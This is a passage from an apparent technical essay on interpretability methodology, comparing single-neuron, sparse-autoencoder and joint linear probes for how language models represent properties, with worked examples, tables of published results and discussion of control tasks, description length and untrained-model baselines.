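An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of 1.67. A feature at half the cutoff rank would then have a best score of about 0.69, and a feature at the cutoff would have 0. Doubling the number of neurons raises the cutoff by about 50%, which improves the scores of all the features below it. But the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, so a growing majority of features have no clean neuron.

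This model is idealised, and nobody has measured its feature ranks directly. If it is roughly right, there is no general answer to whether language models represent properties locally. Single units in the same layer would score almost perfectly for some properties and negligibly for others, and results from a small model would underestimate the best scores in a large one.

### SAE latents as units

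A sparse autoencoder replaces the model's axes with learned ones. Before its nonlinearity, each latent is a weighted sum of the activations, so it measures activity along one direction. Rotating the residual stream and the autoencoder's weights together leaves the latents unchanged. Single-latent scores therefore don't depend on the arbitrary choice of residual-stream coordinates, though they do depend on how the autoencoder was trained.

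*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used single-unit probes to test autoencoder quality, on the premise that a good autoencoder should have a latent for any familiar feature, such as a text's sentiment or language. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, the researchers fitted a logistic probe to each latent separately and recorded the lowest loss. The best latents did substantially better than the best residual-stream coordinates in GPT-2 small, and they also did better in GPT-4. In GPT-4, the scores improved as the autoencoder trained, although its training did not use the task labels.

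Latents have an advantage because there are more of them. GPT-2 small has 768 residual-stream coordinates, while one of the autoencoders had 131,072 latents. But the advantage is limited. For a target along a random direction in 768 equally variable dimensions, the best of 768 coordinates typically scores about 0.014, and the best of 131,072 random directions about 0.027, so a substantial improvement must come mainly from what the autoencoder learned. The paper acknowledges a different weakness, that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

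A good latent is not necessarily better than an ordinary joint probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods applied to the full residual stream, including logistic regression. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the k latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, and performance rose with k. When the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or noisy labels.

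Some individual latents did extremely well, but not always for the expected reason. One latent identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. It had encoded something narrower than the concept, and testing it only on English text could not have revealed this.

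Scores also depend on how a unit's activations are combined across tokens. Averaging them gives equivalent results however the axes are rotated, whereas taking the maximum gives results that depend on the choice of axes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum of each latent raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, while taking the maximum of each residual-stream coordinate worked poorly. The share fell to 8.7% against a stronger residual-stream probe that learned how much weight to give each token.

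Whether a probe uses latents or coordinates can also change how spread out a property appears. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) fitted joint probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On SAE latents, a few weights were large and the rest were near zero. On residual-stream coordinates, all the weights were small. The paper interprets this as most coordinates carrying less signal, but a single direction at an angle to the axes would produce the same pattern. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, a typical weight is 0.016, yet the joint score is 1. The residual-stream probe was in fact more accurate than the SAE probe.

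Nobody knows a real model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether a poor latent score is due to the model or the autoencoder. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Every feature is a direction by construction, and the features are correlated and hierarchical, as concepts are in language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each and scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best.

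None of the autoencoders recovered the features perfectly. Those with the best detectors reconstructed the activations relatively poorly, while another kind reconstructed them well without learning the true features. Similar failures may have affected the comparison by Verma and colleagues, in which neither neurons nor latents consistently had higher typological scores. If no latent predicts a property, the model may still represent it along a single direction that the autoencoder failed to find.

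## Measuring how widely information is spread

Single-unit scores and a joint score don't show how many units carry a property. Suppose the best neuron in a layer scores 0.01 for grammatical number and the joint score is 0.91. A joint probe on a random tenth of the neurons might score 0.5, or it might score less than 0.1. Researchers can tell these cases apart by scoring one joint probe on randomly chosen units and another on the units that remain after removing the best ones.

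### Four patterns

Imagine four layers of 1,000 MLP neurons, each with a joint score of 0.91 for number.

One layer has a single neuron dedicated to number, which scores 0.91, and 999 unrelated neurons. Another layer has 200 exact copies of such a neuron and 800 unrelated ones.

In a layer with partial contributions, every neuron responds slightly to number and has its own independent noise, so each scores 0.01.

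In the last layer, number has a dense direction, and other properties interfere with it. The layer has 1,000 dimensions and represents 1,100 uncorrelated, equally variable properties in superposition, including number. Each property has its own direction at a random angle to the neuron axes. If the properties share the dimensions evenly, each has a joint R² of 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. An average neuron then has an R² of about 0.001 for number, and the best neuron has about 0.01.

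The table gives true scores, as if the data were unlimited, with a newly fitted probe for each set of neurons.

| Pattern | Best single neuron | All 1,000 neurons | Random 100 neurons | After removing the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dedicated neuron | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.09 on average | 0 |
| 200 copies | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Partial contributions | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Dense direction | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

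The best single score and the joint score can't distinguish a dedicated neuron from copies or distinguish partial contributions from a dense direction, but the other two measurements can.

A dedicated neuron and a dense direction have the same average score on random subsets, but the scores vary much more from subset to subset with a dedicated neuron. A random subset of 100 neurons has a one in ten chance of including the dedicated neuron, and it scores 0.91 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With a dense direction, nearly every subset scores between 0.06 and 0.12. The spread of the random scores is therefore worth reporting along with their average.

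Partial contributions and a dense direction differ because of the correlations between neurons. For partial contributions with independent noise, the neurons' ratios of explained to unexplained variance add up, and the first hundred neurons reach more than half of the joint score. In the layer with the dense direction, the neurons are uncorrelated and their scores add up, so a random tenth of the neurons reaches a tenth of the joint score.

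Real layers can mix these patterns. A layer might have one excellent neuron for number and hundreds of weak ones, in which case both the best single score and the score after removal would be high.

### Plotting the score against the number of units

Plotting the joint score against k, the number of neurons in the probe, shows more fully how widely information is spread. One curve uses the k best neurons and the other uses random sets of k neurons. With partial contributions, the two curves coincide because all the neurons are equally good. With a dense direction, the best 100 neurons score 0.40 and random sets of 100 score 0.09, while the best 500 score 0.84 and random sets of 500 score 0.45. The gap between the curves shows how unequal the neurons are. A steep rise in the random curve shows that many different sets of neurons would suffice.

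Stańczak and colleagues measured such a random curve on the 768 output coordinates of multilingual BERT for six grammatical properties, including number in English and voice in Russian. They drew 100 random subsets of each size and trained a new probe on each subset. The score is the share of uncertainty about the property that the probe removes, where 0 means no better than guessing from how often each value of the property occurs and 1 means certainty.

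| Random coordinates | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Together, 100 coordinates score 0.52, almost two thirds of the score for all 768. They would score only 0.11 if the coordinates' scores simply added up. The ratio of explained to unexplained uncertainty grows nearly in proportion to the number of coordinates up to 100, then more slowly. Many coordinates seem to contribute partially, with increasing overlap, though the comparison is rough because this score isn't R².

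These probes had to be trained separately for each subset. In the same paper, a linear probe was trained on all 768 coordinates and then tested with some of them set to zero. It scored −0.28 when 10 random coordinates were kept and −0.06 when 100 were kept, averaged over 29 combinations of language and property. A negative score means that the probe did worse than guessing from the frequencies, but the coordinates could still be informative. Deleting units without refitting the probe measures how much the old probe relied on them, which can be very different from how much information is left.

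The shape of a curve also depends on the property being probed. Stańczak and colleagues found that the curves for grammatical gender rose more slowly in Russian and Polish than in Arabic and Portuguese, and inferred that the information is more dispersed there. But their data had three genders for Russian and Polish and two for the others. A linear probe can separate two classes along one direction, while three classes often need two, so the slower rise might come from the number of labels rather than how the model represents gender.

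### Ways to choose the best units

The curve for the best k units requires a way to find them, and each of the common ways can give a misleading curve.

Ranking units by their single-unit scores takes the least computation, but it ignores overlap. Suppose a layer contains ten copies of a neuron that scores 0.36 and ten other neurons that score 0.30 each with independent noise. The ten top-ranked neurons are the copies, which together score only 0.36, while one copy and nine of the other neurons would score 0.82. The curve would stay flat up to k = 10 and then rise, so a plateau doesn't prove that the rest of the layer contains no further information.

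Ranking neurons by their weights in a joint probe, by contrast, can underrate neurons that have copies. Ridge regression divides the weight equally among copies, so each of ten copies gets a tenth of the weight that one would get alone, and all ten may rank below a much weaker neuron that has no copies. Neurons that only cancel noise can also rank highly, as in the earlier examples of suppression.

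The lasso sets most weights to exactly zero. When several units carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe may keep only one, and small chance differences in the sample can determine which. Because the lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, researchers usually fit a new probe to the selected units.

Greedy selection accounts for overlap because it tests each candidate coordinate together with those already chosen, but it can miss pairs that are useful only in combination. It also requires many probes. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates takes 768 probes for the first, 767 for the second and so on, or about 37,000 in total. Stańczak and colleagues avoided this by training a single probe on random subsets that kept changing, so that the same weights would work reasonably well for any subset. The shared probe scored lower, with 0.35 on 100 random coordinates compared with 0.52 for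 retrained probes.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known claim that a language model stores a property in one unit is older than the transformer models discussed so far. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which processes text in order and updates a fixed-length list of numbers as it goes. The network had 4,096 units and learned to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

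Radford and colleagues fitted a logistic classifier with a lasso penalty to the network's final state after each review. The penalty helped most when there were few labelled examples, which suggested that most units were irrelevant. One unit stood out for its contribution to the classifier. On film reviews, its activations formed clearly separate clusters for positive and negative reviews. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier on all 4,096 units. They concluded from this difference of 0.58 percentage points that the unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains.

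The best single neuron can score nearly as well as all the neurons together even when the information is widely spread, for example if the network contains many copies of that neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how widely sentiment information was spread in two ways. Removing the sentiment neuron barely affected a classifier on the remaining neurons, and sometimes improved it. A classifier on 100 random neurons did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

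So the network had an excellent sentiment detector and also carried much the same information in other units. The random units did better than the sentiment neuron, which suggests that many units each carried part of the information, since a probe on exact copies of that neuron could only have matched it. A hundred units is only 2.4% of the network, so units with partial information must have been common. One unit is enough to classify reviews well, as Radford and colleagues claimed, but they were wrong to infer that the others carried little information about sentiment.

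### From ranked weights to sparse probes

Later researchers looked for sets of neurons instead of single ones. According to Stańczak and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) trained one linear classifier on a whole representation, with a mixture of lasso and ridge penalties, and ranked the neurons by the absolute values of their weights. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) instead modelled the activations for each value of a property, such as singular and plural, as a multivariate normal distribution. The full model already contains the means and covariances for any subset of neurons, so a greedy search over subsets needs no retraining.

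Assuming that coordinates are normally distributed is risky. When Stańczak and colleagues tested this probe on multilingual BERT, it often had the highest accuracy, but its average score fell from −0.15 on 10 random coordinates to −1,067 on all 768. Adding coordinates can't remove information, so a falling score is a sign that the probe fits badly. Here, some coordinates were far from normally distributed, which led the probe to give some wrong answers extremely high probability.

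*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* focused on the number of neurons a probe uses. Its sparse probes are linear classifiers limited to at most k MLP neurons. The experiments covered more than 100 yes-or-no properties, from parts of speech to programming languages, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives average F1 scores on held-out data for four ways of choosing the neurons. For each model and property, the score comes from the best layer.

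| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights in a lasso probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Search for the optimal subset | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

The informed methods' scores differ by less than 0.02, although the difference of means took 0.3 seconds on average and the optimal search took 53 seconds. Copies and suppression could have made the scores differ much more, but for these properties at least, the choice of method had little effect on them. Methods with similar scores can still choose different neurons.

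The scores for random neurons are surprisingly high but hard to interpret. Before each experiment, the study kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest differences of means. The random neurons may have come from this preselected group, which was a sixteenth of the layer in the largest model. F1 also has no fixed chance level. A classifier that always answers yes scores 0.33 if a fifth of the items have the property, and 0.67 if half do.

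An average over 100 properties hides how much they differ. Some neurons seemed to respond only to French text or to code in the programming language Go. But probes for whether a factual statement was false did poorly with few neurons and kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy reached 90%. The study suggests that these probes detected a general reaction to unexpected words, since no small set of neurons seemed to represent falsehood.

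Compound words such as "social security" were in between. Many single neurons distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from others that shared one of its words, but on a wider range of text they also responded to various unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases. A test set with only close alternatives can therefore make a code look more local than it is.

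A low score at k = 1 and a high score at k = 5 can also have a simpler cause than superposition. The study found separate neurons for players of different sports. Suppose five neurons each respond to one sport, and half the people in a dataset are athletes, divided equally among the sports. Each neuron gets an R² of only 0.11 for "is an athlete", and the five together get 1. As with the coloured shapes, the probe tests for a broader category than each neuron represents. Checking which neurons are active together reveals this mismatch, because each athlete activates only one of the five. The check doesn't help when a property is a combination of features, such as "living female footballer", because all the relevant neurons are active at once.

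### Few directions, many coordinates

A single direction can represent a property and still involve most of the units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment in a range of more recent models.

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, counted both the directions and the coordinates a probe needs. To count directions, they projected BERT's activations onto d directions, chosen together with a small nonlinear probe, and found the smallest d that kept accuracy within five percentage points of the best. They needed between 4 and 10 directions, depending on the layer, to predict which of 45 parts of speech a word had.

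They then tested how many of the 768 coordinates the probe needed. Starting from a probe with 10 directions, they repeatedly deleted the coordinate whose removal hurt performance least. They could remove all but about 512 coordinates without much loss in performance, but the probe still needed more than half of the 768. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy began to fall almost immediately.

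One would expect this of residual-stream coordinates, but the study probably overstates how many are necessary. Hernandez and Andreas acknowledge that their greedy deletion could have missed smaller sets, so their result is only an upper bound. They also didn't refit the probe as they deleted coordinates. Stańczak and colleagues did refit theirs and got 86% of the full score with 250 random coordinates, though they studied other properties and a different version of BERT.

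### What a gap between single-unit and joint models means

Jalouzot and colleagues used a gap in scores to decide whether BERT's code is local or distributed. They gave the model 522 short sentences, such as "Which princess sang?", with labels for nine linguistic features. Their models don't predict activations directly. They take two sentences and predict the squared distance between their activations from the features on which the sentences differ:

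distance² ≈ Σ w_f · (1 if the sentences differ in feature f, otherwise 0)

Each weight w_f is zero or positive. For a single-unit model, the distance is the difference between the unit's two activations, while for a joint model it covers all 768 coordinates of a layer.

The joint model did better than the typical single-unit model in every layer, but from layer 4 on, a growing number of outlier units scored about as well as the joint model. Jalouzot and colleagues took this as a sign that some features are local. In layer 5, most of the units fell into four groups, each dominated by one feature: whether the sentence was a question, the type of subject, whether the subject was animate, and tense.

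The gap between the joint and single-neuron scores can be large even when every neuron in the layer is a dedicated plural detector. The plural neuron from the first section has an ordinary score of 0.5, but it scores only 0.14 on squared differences between random pairs of sentences, because squaring the difference between two noisy activations amplifies the noise. In a layer of ten such neurons with independent noise, the joint distance model would score 0.62, and with 768 of them it would score 0.99.

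If each feature had its own unit and the units were independent, the joint distance model couldn't do better than the best single-unit model, because its score would be a weighted average of the single-unit scores. A joint model that beats even the outlier single-unit models therefore indicates that several units share a feature. In van Gelder's terms, this is evidence of extension but not of superposition. Jalouzot and colleagues list redundant units as a possibility in their conclusion.

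They also ranked the units in each layer by single-unit score and added them to the joint model one at a time. The fit was best with between 10 and 100 of the 768 units. A distance treats all units alike, so every irrelevant unit adds noise. If we add 758 unrelated neurons with the same overall variance to the ten plural detectors, the fit of the joint distance model drops from 0.62 to 0.02. A joint linear probe would give the unrelated neurons a weight of zero. The best number of units is the point at which further units add more noise than signal to the distance, so the number of units that carry the features may be much larger.

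Measures based on distance can also miss a distributed code. In the layer with a dense direction, number accounts for only 1/1,100 of the total variance, so it would barely affect the distances between sentences, even though a linear probe could read it with a score of 0.91. One could test whether a feature is easy to read only from BERT's outlier units by removing them and fitting a linear probe to the remaining units.

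### Ten coordinates for grammaticality

The most recent example concerns whether a sentence is grammatical. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested the probes on benchmarks that linguists designed. On BLiMP, a large collection of paired sentences, probes on the best layer scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model.

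To test whether a few units would be enough, they pooled the residual-stream coordinates of all layers, used the lasso to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of them, and fitted a ridge-penalised classifier to the selected coordinates. The probes still worked well at the smallest fraction, which was between 4 and 16 coordinates across the six models. For comparison, they fitted the same classifier to 30 random subsets of each size. These probes also did better than chance on average, but they fell further behind the lasso-selected ones as the subsets got smaller.

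Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across most layers, that some coordinates carry a disproportionate share, and that grammaticality "can potentially be localized to a handful of neurons". The first two conclusions fit the results. Choosing the best of about 100,000 coordinates doesn't explain the scores, because the training set had tens of thousands of sentences and the test sentences came from other datasets.

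The claim about localisation is much weaker, because random sets of 14 coordinates also do noticeably better than chance on average. If only 1% of the coordinates carried any information about grammaticality, a random set of 14 would include at least one of them just 13% of the time, and most random probes would be at chance. Informative coordinates must therefore be fairly common, and the lasso found a particularly good handful of them.

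Very different codes can have a small sufficient subset. In the layer with 200 copies, each copy is a sufficient subset of size one, and there is no more reason to locate number in that copy than in any of the other 199. With partial contributions, any 400 of the 1,000 neurons score 0.80, so two sets with no neuron in common can do equally well. In both cases, two researchers could pick different sets, show that each works, and name each as the location of number.

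A claim that information is localised needs evidence that the chosen neurons are enough to predict it and that the remaining neurons are not. According to *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), the most common way to evaluate a method for finding neurons is to train a classifier on the neurons it selects. This tests only whether the selected neurons are enough. A strong classifier can also perform well even when the method ranks neurons poorly, a problem that Antverg and Belinkov (2021) examined.

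A researcher can easily test the remaining units by removing the selected subset, fitting a new probe to everything else and comparing the scores. They can then keep selecting and removing subsets until the score drops. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* recommends this repeated pruning because a sparse probe may skip important neurons that are redundant in the data. If the fifth set of ten units does about as well as the first, information about the property isn't confined to the first ten.

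For the grammaticality probes, removing only the selected coordinates would not be a fair test. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a coordinate often has a similar value in neighbouring layers. The lasso therefore chooses among many near-copies, and its choice may be partly arbitrary. The selected coordinates came from many layers, with a concentration in the last, but this doesn't show that the same coordinates lack the information one layer earlier. A better test would remove each selected coordinate from every layer before refitting the probe.

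## Control tasks, probe selectivity and confounds

A probe can predict a property accurately without finding a representation of it in the activations. If the activations reveal which word the model is processing, a probe with enough weights can memorize the label for each word, such as plural for "parents" and singular for "parent". Control tasks measure how accurate a probe could be through this kind of memorization.

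### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method with part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. They used 45 tags and the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random tag for each word type (each distinct word), with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags.
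2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. "Parents" might always count as an adverb.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences and subtract this from the accuracy on the real tags.

The difference is the probe's selectivity. Grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and storing its tag. The table gives percentages for ELMo's first layer.

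| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones. The small gain on the real tags could therefore come from memorising words. Even the linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, memorised a lot. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not consistently make the larger ones more selective.

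These figures are historical, but the method is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents control tasks as the standard baseline for probes.

### Selective probes and selective units

Probe selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random labels. It is easy to confuse with unit selectivity, which is how narrowly a unit responds to one property. A neuron that responds only to plural subjects has the highest possible unit selectivity. But a large neural-network probe on that neuron's whole layer might reach 97% accuracy on grammatical number and 93% on random labels, a probe selectivity of only 4 points.

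A probe can be selective for number even when the neuron responds more strongly to tense. For example, a neuron's activation might equal number plus twice tense, with each feature coded as 0 or 1. A probe that classifies every activation above 0.5 as plural is right for three of the four possible values, so its accuracy is 75% if the values are equally common. When thousands of nouns are given random labels instead, a threshold on this neuron is about 50% accurate, so the probe's selectivity is 25 points.

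### Choosing a unit is also a fit

A single-unit probe has one slope and one intercept, so it can memorise almost nothing. Suppose the data contain 100 equally common nouns, each with a random label of 0 or 1, and a neuron's activation depends only on the noun. The neuron's r² with the random labels, which is its control score, averages only about 0.01. If the researcher chose the neuron in advance, subtracting the control score from the real score hardly changes it, so nearly every neuron with a good real score passes the control.

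Picking the best of 2,048 neurons can store up to 11 bits of information about the labels, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. If 2,048 neurons switch on and off at random across 11 nouns, on average one of them matches any given set of 11 binary labels exactly. With 100 nouns, the best of these random neurons typically has an r² of about 0.12 with the labels. Testing on new sentences doesn't lower this, because the same nouns appear in them.

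The control therefore has to repeat the neuron selection, searching all 2,048 neurons for the one that best predicts the random labels, just as a permutation test repeats the search on shuffled targets. A researcher who instead picks the best neuron for number and scores that same neuron on random labels will get about 0.01, and will underestimate tenfold how much the procedure can memorise.

### Random labels only work if the items recur

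A probe can learn the random tag of "parents" only if "parents" was in the training data. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If no test word occurs in training, even a very large probe performs at chance on the control task, so its selectivity does not measure memorisation.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (November 2026), Wang, Mallinar and colleagues trained linear probes for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. As controls for the seven categorical properties, such as part of speech, they gave words random labels. For the five numerical properties, such as the log-probability of a token given the previous one, they gave each token, token pair or token triple a random number drawn from the distribution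 of the real values. They defined selectivity for these five as the real R² minus the control R².

However, the researchers put each pair or triple entirely in either the training set or the test set. The control probe could not learn the random number assigned to a pair it had never encountered, so its R² was negative throughout, and subtracting it produced a selectivity higher than the real score. For example, a real R² of 0.60 and a control R² of −0.05 would give a selectivity of 0.65. With this split, the control measures the error from fitting noise. If the researchers had split the data by sentence, many pairs would have appeared in both sets and the control could have measured memorisation.

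Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint for two categories, the length of a grammatical dependency and its depth in the sentence. These properties depend heavily on context, so the random labels, which depend only on the word, were easier to predict than the real ones. Negative selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing, and scores on the real labels improved during training.

Control labels can also be assigned to other things that recur, such as positions. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control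 that moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another, which preserves the effect of position. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes stayed at about 24% accuracy, which is what position alone allows, while the real probes reached 100%.

When whole languages are held out, the probe never sees the test languages in training, so it can't succeed by memorizing a random label for each language. It may still exploit similarities between languages, and holding out whole families doesn't remove all of these.

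Östling and Kurfalı (2023), in *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations*, therefore restricted the training data further. To predict a property of one language, they trained only on languages from other families and other parts of the world, with no known contact with the test language. They sampled one language per family so that large families didn't dominate, repeated this 401 times, and ran the same procedure with shuffled training labels as a baseline. They applied this test to vectors neural networks had learned for individual languages, including vectors from several earlier studies that had reported typological knowledge. Most showed no sign of it, although vectors from a few of their own models clearly passed.

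This standard requires far more languages than typical single-unit studies have. Östling and Kurfalı had Bible translations in 1,295 languages. They used the regions in the Glottolog database, which treats Europe and most of Asia as one region. Under this standard, Hindi, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish could not serve as training data for one another, so a sample like Verma and colleagues' would leave almost nothing to train on.

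### Counting the cost of the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that combines a probe's accuracy with its complexity. The score is the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. A probe shortens the message by predicting most labels from the activations, but the receiver also needs the probe, so the bits needed to convey it count toward the total.

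In one version, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on them, Alice uses it to compress the next block of labels, and they retrain on everything sent so far. If there are K possible labels, the length of the message is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

The message is short if a probe can learn the rule from a few examples. Random tags need a long message because a probe can't learn a word's tag until that word appears.

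Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. On the word embeddings below the first layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. In the first layer, it was 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. They repeated the embedding comparison with ten versions of the probe. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

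The same accounting works for single units. For a normally distributed target, an R² over n items shortens the message by

−(n/2) log₂(1 − R²) bits

With 20 languages, the best of about 2,000 unrelated neurons typically scores 0.5, which saves 10 bits. Naming the neuron takes 11 bits, so there is no net saving, and the score is about what chance would produce. A neuron that scores 0.3 on 10,000 items saves about 2,600 bits, so the bits needed to name it hardly matter.

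Description length can separate codes that have the same joint score. The 1,000-neuron layers from the previous section both have a joint score of 0.91. If the target is instead continuous and there are 10,000 items, a probe on either layer saves about 17,400 bits before counting the weights. By a standard approximation, each weight takes ½ log₂ n bits, or 6.6 here. If the layer has one dedicated neuron, Alice names it and sends one weight, for a net saving of about 17,350 bits. If every neuron contributes a little, she sends 1,000 weights, and the net saving falls to about 10,700 bits. Having 200 copies of a dedicated neuron adds nothing to the message, since Alice can name any one of them. The result also depends on the choice of axes, because Alice sends weights on particular neurons.

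### Is memorisation a problem?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label without the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. A probe can underestimate the difference, H(T) − H(T | R), but cannot overestimate it except through sampling error, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They also point out that knowing a language involves memorising many words, so it seems odd to penalise a probe for memorising.

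Their theory implies that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, because they determine the sentence. The same is true of a single neuron. If its activation differs for every sentence, even if only in the tenth decimal place, that one number contains all the information about the sentence's grammar. This would not be enough to call the neuron a local representation of grammatical number.

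Mutual information therefore can't distinguish local from distributed codes. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers want to know how easy the information is to extract, and they call for a better definition of ease. Single-unit linear scores rely on a narrow definition, in which information counts only if it can be read from one unit with a single slope. I think that restriction is justified for studying how a layer organises a property, but it makes the scores a poor measure of how much information about the property the layer contains.

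Pimentel and colleagues want baselines that use real predictors instead of random labels. They measure how much more the activations reveal than the word alone does, and call the difference the gain. For part of speech in English, multilingual BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.39 for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages they tested, so most of the information needed for this task is in the word itself.

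### Untrained models

Another baseline is a probe trained on a randomly initialised model, as in the earlier example of film reviews. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to control an estimate of mutual information. However, the two controls can give very different results when probes are scored by accuracy.

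Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried both with GPT-2. These are the accuracies of their linear probe for part of speech, in percent:

| Model | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

Accuracy on the random tags was 13 points lower with an untrained model than with the trained one, using the same kind of probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, presumably because training makes words easier to identify. Low selectivity could mean that the probe is too powerful or that the layer represents words very clearly.

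Hewitt and Liang found a case where the two baselines lead to different conclusions. Probes reached 96.3% accuracy on real tags with an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and 96.6% with ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone shows little benefit from training that layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words.

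Probe performance on untrained models varies widely. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), residual-stream probes reached 94% on the trained model and 84% on a random one. For single-unit scores, a fair comparison again covers the whole search, matching the best neuron in the trained model against the best neuron in each of several untrained copies. Applying this comparison to SAE latents requires a separate autoencoder for each untrained copy.

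### A real correlate passes the control

A control task with random labels can detect a probe that is memorising, but not one that is reading something correlated with the target. Suppose eight of 16 languages put the verb last, and seven of these eight use a non-Latin script, compared with one of the other eight. A neuron that is active only on non-Latin scripts would then have an r² of 0.56 for verb position.

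On random labels, the same neuron averages 0.07. Its score also looks significant, because only 1% of the ways to assign a property to eight of the 16 languages would give a score this high. Description length doesn't reveal the problem either, because the rule is simple and predicts the labels. The neuron passes these checks but isn't evidence about word order, because it contains no information about word order beyond what script reveals. Comparison with an untrained model might expose the problem, since scripts are visible in the input, but training could easily make the neuron distinguish scripts more cleanly and so raise its score.

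A typological score for language-specific units could easily reflect the writing system. Verma and colleagues compared the units selected for a language's original text with those selected for its romanized text. The units common to both were typically less than 30% of all the units selected for either, so two sets of 100 units would typically share at most 46. Removing the accents from romanized Hindi also changed most of the units.

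### Matched data

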